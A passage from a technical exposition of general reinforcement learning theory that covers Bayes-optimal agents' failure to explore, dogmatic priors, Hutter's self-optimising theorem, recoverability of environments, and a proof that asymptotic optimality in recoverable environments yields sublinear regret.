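4. The policy of always taking $\beta$ from the home state has value 1/2 in $\mu$, so its value in the mixture is at least $w(\mu \mid h_{<t})/2 \ge w(\mu)/2$. No policy has a higher value in the mixture than $V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t})$, so $V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) \ge w(\mu)/2$. This contradicts step 2.

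The agent therefore stops taking $\alpha$ before some step $t_0$. Another environment behaves like $\mu$ until $t_0$, after which $\alpha$ gives 1 forever. This environment is also computable, so it is in the class. The agent observes the same things there as in $\mu$, so it keeps taking $\beta$ and receives 1/2 at every step when it could receive 1.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It is easier to see in a smaller class, where $\mu$ has prior weight 1/2 and, for each $T = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, there is an environment with weight $2^{-(T+1)}$ in which $\alpha$ gives 1 for ever from step $T$ onwards. If the agent takes $\alpha$ at step 10 and finds only the corridor, it can rule out every $T$ up to 10. The later values of $T$ then have a total posterior probability of about 0.001. A second attempt is worth less than 0.05, while $\beta$ is worth 0.5, so the agent never tries again, even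 if the true $T$ is 1,000. Each failure leaves only later values of $T$, which have a smaller total weight, but another attempt still gives up nearly all the reward the agent could earn within its horizon.

### The dogmatic prior

In Orseau's proof the agent may explore for some time before it stops, but a badly chosen prior can prevent it from exploring at all. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that makes a Bayes-optimal agent for all computable environments follow any given deterministic computable policy $\pi$, however poor. The agent follows $\pi$ as long as its expected reward under $\pi$ stays above some small number $\varepsilon$.

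Leike's thesis contains a slightly more general construction. Every environment in the class gets a twin, which behaves identically as long as the agent follows $\pi$ but gives reward 0 for ever after the first deviation. The new prior transfers a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of each environment's weight to its twin. If the agent follows $\pi$, an environment and its twin predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule never shifts any weight between them. At every history that $\pi$ can produce, the agent therefore still believes with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ that a deviation would put it in a trap. A deviation has a value of at most

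$$(1-\varepsilon) \cdot 0 + \varepsilon \cdot 1 = \varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an agent that expects a value of 0.3 from $\pi$ will not abandon $\pi$ for an alternative it expects to be worth at most 0.05. It will deviate only if the value it expects from $\pi$ falls almost to that of the trap. The agent also can test its belief about the trap only by deviating.

Such a prior can keep an agent on any bandit arm, or in any loop of an MDP, that gives some reward. An agent predicting a sequence of bits may stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right. Bayesian agents playing a game together can still have this problem after they converge to an equilibrium. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove convergence to a "subjective" equilibrium, where each policy is a best response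 to the agent's own beliefs, and those beliefs can still be wrong about untried actions.

Leike and Hutter accept that a dogmatic prior is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory test that would exclude it. A prior that favours short programs depends on the programming language, and a suitable choice of language makes the prior dogmatic. The change may look modest by one measure, because every environment keeps at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its original weight. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this corresponds to making each original program at most five bits longer. One could require that a reference language can simulate the new one with a short program, but the choice of reference language raises the same question.

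Leike and Hutter attribute the failure to discounting. A discounting agent has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little and relies heavily on its prior, and without enough exploration it never corrects the prior's bias. The agent behaves correctly given its own beliefs, so an asymptotically optimal agent must sometimes explore even when it believes that exploring isn't worth the reward it gives up.

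### The self-optimising theorem

In some classes Bayes-optimal agents do explore enough. In 2002 Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved a sufficient condition. In Leike's formulation, some policy $\pi$ interacts with the true environment $\mu$ and thereby produces the histories $h_{<t}$. The theorem assumes that there are policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ such that, for every environment $\nu$ in the class,

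$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_t}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1 on these histories.}$$

Then the value gap of the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^{*}_{\xi}$ in $\mu$ at the same histories also goes to zero with probability 1.

The proof needs two inequalities. At any history $h_{<t}$, which the formula omits from the values,

$$w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\bigl(V^{*}_{\mu} - V^{\pi^{*}_{\xi}}_{\mu}\bigr) \le \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\bigl(V^{*}_{\nu} - V^{\pi^{*}_{\xi}}_{\nu}\bigr) \le \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\bigl(V^{*}_{\nu} - V^{\pi_t}_{\nu}\bigr).$$

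The first inequality holds because the sum adds only non-negative terms, and the second because no policy has a higher posterior-weighted value than the Bayes-optimal one. The sum on the right goes to zero by assumption. The posterior weight of the true environment converges to a positive number with probability 1, so the gap must also go to zero.

According to Hutter's abstract, if a class admits self-optimising policies, the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising too, meaning that its value converges to the optimal value. Orseau's theorem shows that the Bayes-optimal agent can still fail where another agent succeeds, whether success means strong or weak asymptotic optimality. The two results are compatible because they concern different histories. An asymptotically optimal policy normally does well on the histories it produces itself, whereas Hutter's theorem requires the policies $\pi_t$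 to do well, in every environment of the class, on histories that $\pi$ produced in $\mu$. If $\pi$ explores thoroughly, Hutter's theorem implies only that a Bayes-optimal agent could take over from $\pi$ late and do nearly as well as possible.

To show that the Bayes-optimal agent succeeds on its own, one has to verify the assumption for the histories the agent produces. Hutter notes directly below the theorem that these are hard to characterise, so one usually has to prove the assumption for all action histories. Leike attributes much of the confusion to a later version of the theorem in Hutter's 2005 book, which is not very explicit about how the histories arise. He also considers an agent that would explore until the Bayes-optimal policy's gap is small and then follow that policy. This fails because the agent can't calculate the gap without knowing the true environment.

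Traps such as the two buttons described earlier prevent the class of all computable environments from meeting the condition for all histories.

Finite MDPs without traps can meet the condition. Hutter calls an MDP ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, which for a finite MDP is the same as being communicating, the term used in earlier sections. In a countable class of such MDPs, $\pi_t$ can ignore everything before step $t$, take random actions for a while, estimate the transition probabilities from what it observes, and then follow the optimal policy for these estimates. This works from any history, including those of the Bayes-optimal agent, because the agent can get from any state to any other.

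The random phase must keep getting longer for the estimates to become exact, but its share of the discount weight must shrink to zero. Both are possible if the effective horizon grows without limit. Under the quadratic discount, 100 random steps starting at step 10,000 carry about 1% of the remaining weight, whereas with $\gamma = 0.95$ they carry 99.4% no matter when they start. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in these classes if the horizon grows, but the proof doesn't work for a bounded horizon.

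For a fixed lifespan of $m$ steps without discounting, Hutter outlines a policy that spends about $m^{2/3}$ steps on random actions. The random phase and estimation errors then each cause a loss per step of order $m^{-1/3}$. In a finite class, the Bayes-optimal policy for that lifespan matches this rate up to a constant factor.

The conclusion can also be false with a bounded horizon, because a long detour then has almost the same effect as a trap. Suppose there are two possible MDPs, and $\beta$ gives 0.3 in the home state of both. In the good one, $\alpha$ gives 0.9. In the bad one, which has prior weight 0.9, $\alpha$ leads through 100 steps without reward and back to the home state. With $\gamma = 0.95$, trying $\alpha$ has an expected value of only about 0.09, because almost no weight remains after 100 steps. The agent therefore takes $\beta$ forever, and if the good MDP is the true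 one, its gap is always 0.6. Under the quadratic discount, after step 350 it is better to try $\alpha$ at once than never to try it. The best time to try it is around step 750, when the 100 steps carry only about 12% of the remaining weight. The Bayes-optimal agent takes $\alpha$ then and learns which MDP it is in.

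## Recoverability: when optimal value can be regained after mistakes

An agent with a long enough horizon loses little reward by taking a detour of 100 steps. Other mistakes have permanent effects, and the agent loses most of its reward however much it learns afterwards. Recoverability is the condition that such permanent losses do not occur. It depends on the discount function as well as the environment.

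### Heaven and hell

The standard example consists of two environments in which only the first action matters. In $\mu_1$, action $\alpha$ leads to "hell", where every reward is 0, and action $\beta$ leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1. In $\mu_2$, $\alpha$ leads to heaven and $\beta$ leads to hell. Hutter described this pair in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and Leike takes it from Hutter's 2005 book.

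A policy that starts with $\alpha$ has regret $m$ after $m$ steps in $\mu_1$ and regret 0 in $\mu_2$, and the reverse holds for a policy that starts with $\beta$. Randomising doesn't help, because a policy that takes $\alpha$ first with probability $p$ has regret $pm$ in $\mu_1$ and $(1-p)m$ in $\mu_2$, and the larger of these is at least $m/2$. Every policy therefore has linear regret in at least one of the two environments.

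The agent can identify the environment with certainty from its first reward, but by then its choices no longer matter. The value gap is then zero, as with the broken machine, so every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this effect of traps as one reason researchers typically assume ergodic environments, where the possible trajectories are the same under every policy.

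In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter uses the pair of environments to show that no single policy can match the reward of every other policy in every environment, even to within an amount that grows more slowly than the agent's lifespan. He still expects this to be possible in what he calls passive environments, which the agent's output does not influence. Sequence prediction is an example, since a wrong prediction does not change what comes next.

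### The definition

Passive environments are a small class, and an agent can often undo the effects of its actions. Leike and colleagues therefore assume only that the effects on value fade. An environment $\nu$, with optimal policy $\pi^{*}_{\nu}$, satisfies their recoverability assumption if

$$\sup_{\pi}\, \Bigl|\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi^{*}_{\nu}}_{\nu}\bigl[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\bigl[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\bigr] \,\Bigr| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty .$$

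Both terms contain the optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}$, so both describe an agent that acts optimally from step $t$ onwards. In the first term the agent has followed the optimal policy from the start, while in the second it has followed some other policy $\pi$ for the first $t-1$ steps. In $\mu_1$ the first term is 1 for every $t \ge 2$, and the second is 0 if $\pi$ starts with $\alpha$, so in that case the difference stays at 1.

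The supremum is taken over earlier policies separately for each $t$, so the worst policy can change with $t$. This is stricter than requiring that the agent can eventually regain optimal value after following any fixed policy. Suppose that an action is available only once in the agent's life, and that taking it at step $n$ stops all reward until step $2n$. Each fixed policy eventually regains full value. But for every $t$ there is a policy that takes the action at step $t-1$, just before the switch, and under geometric or subgeometric discounting this agent loses almost all of its attainable value when $t$ is large. The environment is therefore not recoverable.

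Recoverability limits only the losses that depend on the agent's behaviour, because the expectation averages over chance events, including those that no policy can influence. If a coin toss at the first step sends the agent to heaven or hell regardless of its action, the expected optimal value is 1/2 under every policy, and the environment is recoverable even though the agent has a 50% chance of ending up in hell. A machine that breaks down permanently at step 1,000 whatever the agent does is also compatible with recoverability.

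Leike and colleagues explain the definition as a comparison with the worst policy, but because it uses an absolute value, it also covers policies that end up in a better position than the optimal one. Such policies can exist because the optimal policy maximises discounted reward. In the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.95$, the optimal policy takes ten good steps followed by nothing over a steady reward of 0.3. From step 11 onwards, the optimal value is 0 after following the optimal policy and 0.3 after choosing the steady reward, so the environment isn't recoverable.

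By the triangle inequality, the definition is equivalent to one that compares every pair of policies instead of comparing each policy with the optimal one. The difference between the expected optimal values at step $t$ after following the two policies must tend to zero as $t$ grows, uniformly over all pairs. In the long run, the agent's past behavior must therefore have almost no effect on the value it can expect if it acts optimally from then on.

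Recoverability is defined in terms of the optimal policy for $\nu$, so it means that an agent that already knows $\nu$ could make up for earlier mistakes. It does not guarantee that an agent that has to learn $\nu$ will do so, and the theorem on sublinear regret needs asymptotic optimality as an additional assumption.

Every environment, including heaven and hell, trivially satisfies the condition if the discount function gives no weight to anything after some fixed step, because all values are 0 from then on by convention. The regret theorem excludes this case by requiring positive weights throughout.

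### Where there is nothing to recover

In a bandit, the optimal value after any history is the mean reward of the best arm, so the difference in the definition is zero at every step. Bandits are therefore recoverable under every discount function with positive weights.

Hutter's passive environments are recoverable for a similar reason. Suppose an agent forecasts tomorrow's weather and receives a reward of 1 if the forecast is right. The optimal value depends on the weather so far, but the agent's forecasts have not influenced the weather, so the expected optimal value is the same under every policy.

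### Communicating MDPs

In a communicating MDP, an agent can usually end up in a much worse state, but it can always get back. For each pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other in the fewest expected steps. Let $D$ be the largest of these minimum expected times, which is finite if there are finitely many states. How much value can an agent lose by being in the wrong state?

Suppose that the discount weights never increase. At step $t$ one agent is in state $s$ and another is in a better state $s'$. The first agent travels to $s'$ by the quickest policy and arrives after $\tau$ steps. It then acts as the second agent would have acted from step $t$ onwards, only $\tau$ steps later. In an MDP the rewards that follow have the same distribution as the second agent's rewards, but a reward that had weight $\gamma_{t+i}$ now has weight $\gamma_{t+\tau+i}$. Since no reward exceeds 1,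 the delay costs at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \bigl(\gamma_{t+i} - \gamma_{t+\tau+i}\bigr) = \Gamma_t - \Gamma_{t+\tau} \le \tau\, \gamma_t .$$

The expected value of $\tau$ is at most $D$. Writing $V^{*}_t(s)$ for the optimal value in state $s$ at step $t$ and dividing by $\Gamma_t$ gives

$$V^{*}_t(s') - V^{*}_t(s) \le D\, \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma_t} .$$

This holds for every pair of states in both directions, so it also bounds the difference in the definition of recoverability. The ratio $\gamma_t/\Gamma_t$, which is the share of the remaining weight that falls on the current step, goes to zero exactly when the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ grows without limit for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Every finite communicating MDP is therefore recoverable if the weights never increase and the horizon grows in this way.

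The random phase in Hutter's self-optimising policies eventually reduces value only slightly, for the same reason. He requires $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$ to go to 1, which rules out geometric discounting.

The table gives the largest possible loss from a delay of exactly 100 steps. This loss occurs if the agent receives no reward during the delay and would otherwise have received a reward of 1 at every step.

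| Discount function | Loss at $t = 100$ | At $t = 10{,}000$ | At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Subgeometric | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Power (quadratic) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

At the start, an agent with the subgeometric discount loses more value from the delay than one that discounts geometrically with $\gamma = 0.99$. A million steps later, the same delay reduces the subgeometric agent's value by only a twentieth.

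Under geometric discounting, a mistake in an MDP causes the same loss whenever it occurs, because neither the MDP nor the discounting changes over time. Leike and colleagues note that, to be recoverable, the environment would have to allow faster recovery as time goes on. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the requirement is even stronger. A single step at which the agent receives 0 instead of 1 always lowers the value by 0.01, so recovery must eventually be instantaneous, or the amount of reward at stake must shrink to zero.

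They conclude that communicating environments are not recoverable under geometric discounting. This must mean that not every communicating environment is recoverable, since a bandit is a communicating MDP with one state and is recoverable under any geometric discount.

The number of states has to be finite. Consider an endless corridor where the first position, home, gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. The agent can move one position in either direction at each step, so it can reach any position from any other in finite time. But at time $t$, an agent that has walked away from home since the first step needs about $t$ steps to return. Under the quadratic discount these steps carry about half of the remaining weight, however large $t$ is, and under the subgeometric discount they carry nearly all of it. A growing horizon is enough only if the steps needed to return carry a vanishing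 share of the remaining weight.

### When the optimal policy has linear regret

Fast discounting can also make the optimal policy a poor benchmark. Suppose the agent starts in a loop that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. It can leave at any time, and after ten steps without reward it reaches a second loop that gives a reward of 1 at every step. From there, one step without reward leads back to the first loop, so the MDP is communicating.

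With $\gamma = 0.9$, leaving has a value of $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ and staying has a value of 0.5, so the optimal policy stays forever. Over $m$ steps it earns $0.5m$, while an agent that leaves at once earns $m - 10$. The regret of the optimal policy is therefore $0.5m - 10$ for $m \ge 20$, which is 490 after 1,000 steps and grows by 0.5 per step.

The agent is not trapped and could leave at any moment, but it stays because leaving is never worthwhile under its discounting. Recoverability fails here because an agent that left at the first step has an optimal value of 1 at every late step, while one that followed the optimal policy has 0.5.

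Under the subgeometric discount, the same agent eventually leaves. From about step 48, leaving at once is better than staying for ever, but the optimal policy is to wait until about step 61, because the agent can also leave later. Until then, waiting one more step earns $0.5\gamma_t$ now, which is more than the $\gamma_{t+10}$ it gives up later. Once the agent leaves, its regret stays at 30. If the way to the better loop takes 100 steps instead of ten, the optimal policy is to leave only after about 5,300 steps, but regret still stops growing.

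Choosing a larger $\gamma$ solves the problem in a given environment, but no single value solves it in all of them. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent leaves the first loop for a ten-step detour but stays in it forever if the detour takes 69 steps or more.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (2017), call the recoverability assumption necessary because without it even the optimal policy may have linear regret. The assumption therefore cannot simply be dropped from the theorem, but a particular environment can violate it without causing linear regret for the optimal policy. With $\gamma = 0.95$, for example, leaving is worth about 0.60, so the optimal policy leaves at the first step and its regret never exceeds 5. The environment is still not recoverable, because an agent that has stayed in the first loop until step $t$ has an optimal value of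 0.60 instead of 1.

### Partially observable environments

In most environments of interest in general reinforcement learning, the agent cannot observe the full state. Leike and colleagues state that every weakly communicating POMDP with finitely many states is recoverable if the effective horizon grows, but neither their paper nor Leike's thesis includes a proof.

Leike uses "weakly communicating" for the property that the MDP literature calls "communicating". In that literature, "weakly communicating" describes a larger class of MDPs, which may also have states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The difference does not matter for fully observed MDPs, because the probability that the agent is still in one of these temporary states at step $t$ goes to zero uniformly over all policies, and the argument for communicating MDPs applies to the remaining states.

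That argument fails when states are hidden, because an agent that travels to a better state $s'$ may not notice that it has arrived, in which case it doesn't know when to start acting as if it were in $s'$.

If an agent cannot see its rewards, being able to reach every hidden state is not sufficient for recoverability. Suppose that a hidden switch is on the left or the right, and the agent knows which at the start. Pressing the button on the same side as the switch gives a reward of 1, and pressing the other gives 0. A third action gives 0 and spins the switch, which lands on each side with probability 1/2. It takes two spins on average to get the switch from either side to the other. But after one spin the agent no longer knows where the switch is, so the best expected reward it can get falls from 1 to 0.5 per step forever.

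In the setting used here, the reward is part of the percept. After a spin the agent presses either button, sees from the reward where the switch is, and has lost at most two steps of reward in total. This idea can be extended to all finite POMDPs that are communicating in the hidden states:

1. Let $s'$ be the hidden state from which the agent could earn the highest long-run average reward if it knew it was there. The agent takes random actions for a random number of steps, smaller than the number of states. Whatever state it is in, it has at least some fixed positive probability of being in $s'$ at the end. Hutter uses nearly the same estimate for random actions in MDPs.
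2. It then follows a policy that would come close to the highest average from $s'$. After a trial period it begins to check its average reward since the start of the attempt. If this average falls clearly below the target, the agent goes back to random actions.
3. If the trial period is long enough, each attempt has at least some fixed positive probability of never falling below the target. With probability 1 the agent therefore starts over only finitely many times, and its long-run average comes close to the highest.

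The best long-run average reward is thus the same whatever the agent has done before and however little it knows about the current state. This supports the claim about POMDPs but does not quite prove it, because recoverability concerns discounted value. A proof would also have to show that the optimal discounted value approaches this average as the horizon grows, uniformly over all beliefs the agent might hold about the hidden state. This seems likely for discount functions whose weights never increase. The switch example also indicates that the claim requires finitely many states and an agent that observes its rewards.

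### How recoverability differs from ergodicity

Leike and colleagues distinguish recoverability from ergodicity, which they use to mean that the agent returns to a starting state whatever policy it follows. Recoverability requires only that the agent can regain value once it switches to the optimal policy. For example, two rooms connected by an open door form a communicating MDP that is not ergodic, because a policy can stay in one room forever, but the MDP is still recoverable under a growing horizon.

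Recoverability also depends on value, not on whether the agent can return to earlier states. If the door between the rooms locks behind the agent, the MDP is no longer communicating. But if the best reward in each room is 0.7 per step, the agent loses nothing by walking through the door, and the environment is recoverable under any discount function with positive weights. Many irreversible actions in practice are like this. A cook cannot uncrack an egg, but this matters for recoverability only if it affects the reward the cook can still obtain much later.

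Conversely, ergodicity does not guarantee recoverability if the horizon stays bounded. Suppose that a home state gives reward 1 per step and that the agent can enter a path that leads back home after 100 steps without reward. At each step at home, it also slips onto the path with probability 0.001, even if it tries to stay. Every policy keeps visiting every state, so the MDP is ergodic. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that otherwise acts optimally but enters the path on purpose just before step $t$ lowers its expected optimal value by about 0.54, whether $t$ is 1,000 or one million. Under the subgeometric or the quadratic discount, the loss goes to zero as $t$ grows.

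## How recoverability turns asymptotic optimality into sublinear regret

Asymptotic optimality alone doesn't limit regret, as the heaven-and-hell pair shows, because only regret includes what the agent has already lost. In a recoverable environment this difference matters less, because the value an agent can still obtain late in its life hardly depends on its earlier actions. Leike and colleagues used this in 2016 to prove that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret.

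### The theorem

Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $\mu$ the true environment. The theorem has three premises:

- The discount weights are all positive, they never increase, and for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ grows more slowly than $t$.
- The environment $\mu$ is recoverable under this discount function.
- The policy $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal in mean in $\mu$.

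The conclusion is that $R_m(\pi,\mu)/m \to 0$ as $m$ grows.

None of these premises involves the agent's prior or the other environments in the class. In Leike's thesis, the third premise is explicitly about a class containing only $\mu$, so it doesn't matter how $\pi$ came to act well in $\mu$.

Geometric and subgeometric discounting both satisfy the first premise. The theorem covers far more environments under subgeometric discounting, because the growing horizon of subgeometric discounting makes every finite communicating MDP recoverable.

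The optimal policy for $\mu$ therefore has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment, because its value gap is always zero. Discounting may still lead it to choose a small reward now over a large one later, but the average reward lost per step to such choices goes to zero.

As a second consequence, Leike and colleagues concluded in 2017 that every countable class of recoverable environments is learnable, meaning that some algorithm has sublinear regret in every environment in the class. This follows because Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class.

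### Comparing the agent with the best policy for $m$ steps

For each $m$, let $\pi_m$ be a policy with the highest expected reward over the first $m$ steps. Such a policy exists because there are only finitely many deterministic ways to act for $m$ steps. Let

$$d_k = \mathbb{E}^{\pi_m}_{\mu}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[r_k]$$

be the amount by which the agent is expected to fall behind $\pi_m$ at step $k$. This number lies between $-1$ and 1 and depends on $m$. The regret $R_m$ is the sum of $d_1, \dots, d_m$.

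The premises say nothing directly about individual steps. They concern discounted sums, so the proof first bounds the discounted average of all the differences from step $t$ onwards:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k d_k = \mathbb{E}^{\pi_m}_{\mu}\bigl[V^{\pi_m}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\bigl[V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\bigr].$$

The second equality holds because the average of a policy's value over the histories it produces is just its expected discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. The bound on $D_t$ takes three steps:

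1. Replace $V^{\pi_m}_{\mu}$ by the optimal value $V^{*}_{\mu}$. This can only increase the right-hand side.
2. By recoverability, the expected optimal value at step $t$ is almost the same whether the agent has followed $\pi_m$ or $\pi$ until then. The difference goes to zero as $t$ grows.
3. By asymptotic optimality in mean, the expected optimal value after following $\pi$ exceeds the expected value of $\pi$ by an amount that also goes to zero.

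Therefore, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a step $t_0$ after which $D_t$ stays below $\varepsilon$. The same $t_0$ works for every $m$ because recoverability bounds the loss over all earlier policies at once. The argument would fail without this uniformity, because the best policy can change with $m$, and $t_0$ might then grow with $m$.

### From discounted sums to plain sums

Knowing that every discounted average $D_t$ is small, how can one bound the plain sum of the $d_k$? Leike and colleagues adapt a technique from Hutter, who used it in 2006 to relate discounted value to average reward. They express the plain sum as a weighted sum of discounted averages. Let $A_t = (\gamma_t d_t + \dots + \gamma_m d_m)/\Gamma_t$ be the part of $D_t$ that comes from the steps up to $m$. The task is to find weights $b_t$ such that

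$$d_{t_0} + \dots + d_m = b_{t_0} A_{t_0} + \dots + b_m A_m .$$

On the right, $d_k$ appears once for every $t$ from $t_0$ to $k$, each time multiplied by $\gamma_k b_t/\Gamma_t$. Its total coefficient must be 1, so

$$\gamma_k \sum_{t=t_0}^{k}\frac{b_t}{\Gamma_t} = 1 \quad \text{for every } k \text{ from } t_0 \text{ to } m .$$

For $k = t_0$ this gives $b_{t_0} = \Gamma_{t_0}/\gamma_{t_0}$. For later steps, subtracting the condition for $t-1$ from the condition for $t$ leaves $b_t/\Gamma_t = 1/\gamma_t - 1/\gamma_{t-1}$, and hence

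$$b_t = \frac{\Gamma_t}{\gamma_t} - \frac{\Gamma_t}{\gamma_{t-1}} .$$

The weights are never negative because $\gamma_t$ never exceeds $\gamma_{t-1}$. When they are added up, most terms cancel in pairs, and the total is

$$\sum_{t=t_0}^{m} b_t = m - t_0 + 1 + \frac{\Gamma_{m+1}}{\gamma_m} .$$

The averages $A_t$ stop at step $m$, whereas $D_t$ includes all later steps. Adding and subtracting these steps gives an exact identity:

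$$\sum_{k=t_0}^{m} d_k = \sum_{t=t_0}^{m} b_t D_t - \frac{\Gamma_{m+1}}{\gamma_m}\, D_{m+1} .$$

Each $D_t$ in the sum is below $\varepsilon$, and $D_{m+1}$ is at least $-1$. The ratio $\Gamma_{m+1}/\gamma_m$ is at most $H_m(\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$, since the next $H_m(\varepsilon)$ steps carry at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight and none of them has a weight above $\gamma_m$. The steps before $t_0$ add less than $t_0$ to the regret. Together these estimates give the bound in the lemma of Leike and colleagues:

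$$R_m \le (1-\varepsilon)\,t_0 + \varepsilon\,(m+1) + H_m(\varepsilon)\,\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} .$$

When we divide by $m$, the first term goes to zero because $t_0$ is fixed, and the last does because the horizon grows more slowly than $m$. So for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the regret per step is eventually at most slightly more than $\varepsilon$.

Suppose that $D_t$ stays below 0.01 from step 10,000 on. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the horizon $H_m(0.01)$ is 90 steps, and the bound on the regret after a million steps is about 20,000. Under the subgeometric discount, the horizon at step one million is about 9,200 steps, and the bound is about 29,300.

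The last term is there because, in a discounted average, a gain just after step $m$ can offset a loss just before it. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an agent could fall behind by 1 at each of the last 13 steps before $m$ and get ahead by 1 at every step afterwards, and no $D_t$ would rise above zero. The best policy for $m$ steps may give up later rewards for earlier ones in this way, since rewards after step $m$ don't count towards its total.

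The table shows the weights and the size of this final correction for the three discount functions used earlier.

| Discount function | $b_t$ after the first weight | $\Gamma_{m+1}/\gamma_m$ | At $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Subgeometric | about $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$ | about $2\sqrt{m}$ | about 2,000 |
| Power (quadratic) | 2 | $m$ | 1,000,000 |

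Under the quadratic discount, the correction alone can be as large as the number of steps, so the lemma gives no useful bound.

### Zero and oscillating weights

The discount weights must be positive, as the following example shows. A bandit has one arm that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives 0. If the discount function gives weight $0.95^t$ to odd steps and no weight to even steps, an agent that pulls the good arm at odd steps and the bad arm at even steps always has a value gap of zero, but its regret grows by 1 every two steps. Hutter uses the same pattern to show that discounted value and average reward can differ.

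Positive weights that go up and down cause a similar problem. One example is the subgeometric discount with the weight of every even step halved. At each odd step, the agent chooses to receive either 0.6 immediately or 1 at the next step, and it gets no other reward. Since the next step has less than half the weight, the optimal policy always takes the 0.6. It earns 300 in 1,000 steps, while always choosing the other option would earn 500, so its regret grows by 0.2 per step. The environment is recoverable, because each choice affects only the current and next rewards. Each step's share of the remaining weight also goes to zero.

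The weights can also oscillate gradually, as in another of Hutter's examples, where they are $(2+\cos(\pi\sqrt{2t}))/t^2$. Neighbouring weights become almost equal, and the waves get longer. If the rewards alternate between runs of 1s and 0s in step with these waves, the average reward converges to 0.5. The cosine averages about $-2/\pi$ over the runs of 1s and $2/\pi$ over the runs of 0s, so the discounted value converges to $(2-2/\pi)/4 \approx 0.34$. Hutter gives $1/2 - 1/\pi \approx 0.18$, which does not match these weights, but both values differ from 0.5. This difference between the average reward and the discounted value cannot occur in the limit if the weights never increase.

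### Traps and too little exploration

The second step of the proof fails if the environment is not recoverable. In heaven and hell, the best policy reaches an optimal value of 1, and an agent that chose wrongly reaches 0. The difference $D_t$ is therefore 1 at every later step, although the agent's value gap is zero. The same step fails without a trap in the earlier example of two loops with $\gamma = 0.9$.

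Recoverability without asymptotic optimality isn't enough for sublinear regret either. Hutter points out that a Bayes-optimal agent can get stuck with an inferior bandit arm for any $\gamma < 1$. Its regret then grows linearly, even though every bandit is recoverable.

### How fast the horizon may grow

Leike and colleagues justify the condition on the horizon by arguing that if the horizon grows linearly, the agent might infinitely often spend a constant fraction of its current horizon exploring. Each time, this would add regret equal to a constant fraction of the total so far.

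This does not seem to be a counterexample, because such an agent would not be optimal in mean. Suppose that under the quadratic discount it explores from step $t$ to step $1.1t$ and loses 1 per step. These steps carry about 9% of the remaining weight, so its value gap at step $t$ is at least 0.09. The expected gap can therefore go to zero only if the probability of such an exploration does, and in that case the expected loss per step also goes to zero.

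A small change to the proof, which is not in their paper, extends the theorem to horizons that grow linearly. Regret over $m$ steps does not depend on what $\pi_m$ does after step $m$, so $\pi_m$ may as well switch to the optimal policy at step $m+1$. Then

$$D_{m+1} \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi_m}_{\mu}\bigl[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{1:m})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\bigl[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{1:m})\bigr],$$

where $h_{1:m}$ is the history of the first $m$ steps, and the right-hand side goes to zero by recoverability. For large $m$, $D_{m+1}$ is therefore at least $-\varepsilon$ instead of merely at least $-1$. The final correction in the identity is then at most $\varepsilon\,\Gamma_{m+1}/\gamma_m$, which is $\varepsilon m$ under the quadratic discount. Since the weights $b_t$ add up to at most $2m$ there, the regret is at most $t_0 + 3\varepsilon m$. In general it is enough that $\Gamma_t/\gamma_t$ is at most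 a constant times $t$.

Hutter's theorem on discounted value and average reward has the same condition. It covers horizons that grow linearly because it assumes that the discounted value converges, which bounds that value from both sides. The 2016 lemma assumes only that $D_t$ is not much above zero, so it requires a horizon that grows more slowly.

The regret theorem is false without a linear bound on the growth of $\Gamma_t/\gamma_t$. For every non-increasing discount function for which $\Gamma_t/(t\gamma_t)$ is unbounded, Hutter constructs a sequence of 0s and 1s whose discounted value goes to 0, although at infinitely many times at least half of its terms so far are 1s. If a bandit agent pulls the arm worth 0 wherever this sequence has a 1, and the arm worth 1 otherwise, its value gap goes to 0 but its regret is not sublinear.

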